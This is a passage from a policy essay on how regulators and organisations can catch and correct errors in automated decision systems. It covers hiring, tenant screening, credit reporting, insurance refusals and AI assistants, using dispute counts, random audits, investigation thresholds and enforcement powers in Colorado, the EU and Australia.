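The gap is wider when one company builds a system and others use it. Suppose 500 employers use the same hiring tool, each on 200 applicants a year. If a fault wrongly rejects 1% of all applicants, or 1,000 people, and one in 50 of them disputes the decision, there will be 20 disputes. The developer could learn a lot from seeing them together, but they are spread over 500 employers, most of which receive none. Colorado's law requires developers to tell the companies that use a system about its limits, but it doesn't require those companies to send disputes back to the developer.

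Voluntary action probably won't close this gap. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) argues that without legislation and reporting standards, companies have little incentive to acknowledge problems publicly, because doing so exposes them to legal and commercial risk. Dai and colleagues know of no public mechanism in mainstream use that combines individual reports about an AI system.

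### Reviewing with independent evidence

A human reviewer who has only the information the system used will often repeat its mistake. Suppose a tenant screening tool attaches someone else's eviction to an applicant. Rereading the tool's report won't reveal the error, but the court file might, for example by showing a different date of birth. A useful review therefore has to include evidence from outside the original decision, which is the intent of Colorado's law. The word "available" in that law could weaken the rule if companies take it to mean evidence they already hold.

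The main evidence for this measure comes from the credit bureaus. Credit disputes fix many errors in the bureau's copy of a record, but few in the furnisher's own records. The National Consumer Law Center suggests that states make clear in their credit reporting laws that the bureau must show an entry is verifiable. This would help people who can't prove they never owed a debt, but bureaus would also delete some real debts whose paperwork is missing.

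Independent review of 38 million disputed items would cost a bureau $190 million a year if it paid staff $30 an hour and each item took ten minutes. The bureau could limit this review to disputes in which the person's evidence contradicts the record. If those were a tenth of the total, the cost would fall to $19 million. An AI model could help find them if someone regularly checked a sample of the disputes it excluded.

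This measure works less well for predictions. A reviewer can check the facts behind a prediction and see how the system treated similar applicants, but judging whether the model predicts well requires tests on many cases.

### Auditing decisions that nobody disputed

Random audits can be cheap. Appeal figures alone are consistent with an error rate anywhere from 9% to 98% among Medicare Advantage refusals. Suppose an insurer had independent doctors review 400 randomly chosen refusals that nobody had appealed, and they found 120 to be wrong. The error rate among all the insurer's unappealed refusals would then probably be between about 25% and 35%. At $200 per review, the audit would cost $80,000.

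The audit costs more if the overseer wants a separate estimate for every group or type of treatment. Disputes can help the overseer decide where to take extra samples, but part of the audit should always be fully random, or it will keep missing people who never complain.

Another problem for auditors of AI assistants is that nobody can read millions of private conversations. Dai and colleagues describe how Anthropic's Clio system groups Claude conversations by topic and has Claude label each group. An auditor could use these groups to choose which kinds of conversation to sample. But Clio only shows how people use the model, so someone would still have to judge whether the answers were good.

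### Publishing figures that others can interpret

A company that reports 500 disputes might have made 10,000 decisions or 10 million, so it should also publish the number of decisions. We know that Instagram's 489 appeals were a tiny fraction of its decisions, for example, only because the EU's platform figures include the number of demotions. Companies should also publish how many people disputed decisions, how many disputes were rejected without investigation and how many were upheld. Breaking all these figures down by type of decision and software version would make a fault easier to locate.

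Companies can manipulate such figures. Hiding the dispute form would lower the number of disputes, and relabelling outcomes could change the share of disputes upheld without changing any decision. The credit bureaus' complaint figures changed sharply when the bureaus changed how they closed cases. Standard definitions and occasional checks of the replies would help.

Publishing the results of random audits alongside the number of disputes would make hidden dispute forms much easier to detect. If an audit suggests that a system wrongs 30,000 people a year, and investigation finds 600 justified disputes, then about one wronged person in 50 is disputing the decision. If that share fell, the dispute process might be failing, even if the number of disputes looked normal.

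### Deciding in advance when to investigate the cause

The Australian government had no duty to review income averaging, no matter how often the country's tribunal rejected it. A rule could create that duty after a set number of rejections. For instance, a department might have to examine any calculation method that independent reviewers reject five times on the same ground, then either change it or defend it in public.

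Dai and colleagues also want particular patterns in the reports to trigger particular actions. Examiners have found furnishers that ignored nearly every dispute for months, so credit regulators could start with a simpler rule that suspends such a furnisher's data until it responds. That rule would need no advanced statistics.

For weaker patterns, a higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real problems. In the invented example, each group files an average of 5.45 disputes a year when nothing is wrong. With 1,000 such groups and a threshold of 12 disputes, about ten groups will trigger an investigation each year by chance. Raising the threshold to 15 cuts these false alarms to about one every two years. But a group in which half the decisions are wrong, and which files 12 or 13 disputes a year on average, would then trigger an investigation in only about one year in four, instead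 of six in ten. The lower threshold is better if each investigation starts with a small sample of cases.

Publishing the exact threshold could help a company stay just below it, or help a credit repair firm push a rival's customers above it. An overseer can limit this by also investigating some groups at random.

### Extending a correction to everyone affected

Once an organisation finds the cause of an error, it should search for other people affected and correct their cases without waiting for them to dispute. Michigan did this when it reviewed its old fraud findings. The search is easier if the organisation has recorded which software version made each decision. Colorado's law requires companies to keep compliance records for three years, and these may include version numbers and change logs.

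A broad correction can create new errors. Michigan probably cleared some people who had been working while claiming benefits. Some harms are also hard to undo. A person who lost a flat to a wrong score can't get it back when the score changes. With a learned model, it may be impossible to tell exactly which other decisions share the fault, so the organisation may have to re-examine every decision that resembles the known mistakes.

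The duty could also make organisations fight disputes harder. If admitting one error means paying 10,000 people, a company has a strong reason to deny the error or settle quietly. Lawmakers could reduce this by having a pattern or an outside finding trigger the duty, rather than the company's own admission. They could also reward companies that search voluntarily. For example, Congress could protect furnishers from lawsuits over errors they fix within 30 days only if they also look for the same mistake in other accounts.

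### Stopping false claims without rejecting real ones

Organisations need some defence against mass-produced disputes, but the credit bureaus' filters rejected disputes because they used official sample letters. An identity check should establish only who is writing. People should have several ways to prove their identity, including one that doesn't rely on the disputed record, which may contain another person's details.

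The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to temporarily stop processing disputes from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones, after a warning. This is a more targeted defence than penalising similar wording because it depends on a record of bad claims. It works less well against a firm that files each claim under a different client's name.

An organisation should fully investigate a random sample of the disputes that any filter rejects. If the filter rejected 1,000 disputes and a sample of 100 contained 15 real errors, the organisation would have turned away roughly 150 people with real errors. It could then decide whether the savings justified turning those people away, and an overseer could disagree.

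### Combining reports without exposing people

Comparing groups can require sensitive data. To tell whether a loan model's errors hurt one ethnic group more than others, an analyst must know or estimate who belongs to that group. People may have good reason not to want a lender to hold that information.

The EU's 2026 regulation makes such comparisons easier. Developers and users of AI systems may now process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and no other data would do. They must protect the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. However, the regulation doesn't oblige most of them to look for bias. It also forbids giving other parties access to the data, which could make it harder for an independent auditor to check the results.

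Written accounts need protection too, since they may contain medical or financial details. An organisation could publish the counts for larger groups and let approved researchers read the accounts under supervision. Small groups would benefit less, because a count of three may identify someone, so they depend more on a regulator that can see the full data.

### Giving an outside body the power to act

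Australia's tribunal and the EU's platform dispute bodies issued useful rulings that the organisations concerned could ignore or apply to only one case. An outside body needs the power and staff to demand data and order a change to the system.

The EU's AI Office now supervises assistants whose developer also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, as well as AI in the largest online platforms. It can demand access to a system and order the company to comply with the AI Act. If the company refuses, the office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. It must publish its decisions on non-compliance. But the office can only enforce the Act, and bad advice from a model may not violate it.

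In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. Lawmakers set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one full-time employee's time. From 2028 the attorney general must report the number of enforcement actions, but nobody has to report the number of disputes.

Relying on a single regulator is risky, as the CFPB's retreat in 2025 showed. The National Consumer Law Center notes that state attorneys general can also enforce the federal credit reporting law, and that about half the states have credit reporting laws of their own. In 2015, 32 attorneys general reached a settlement with the three credit bureaus that covered disputes, mixed files and identity theft. Having several enforcers raises costs for companies, which may face conflicting demands, but it makes oversight less likely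 to stop when one agency stops enforcing the law.
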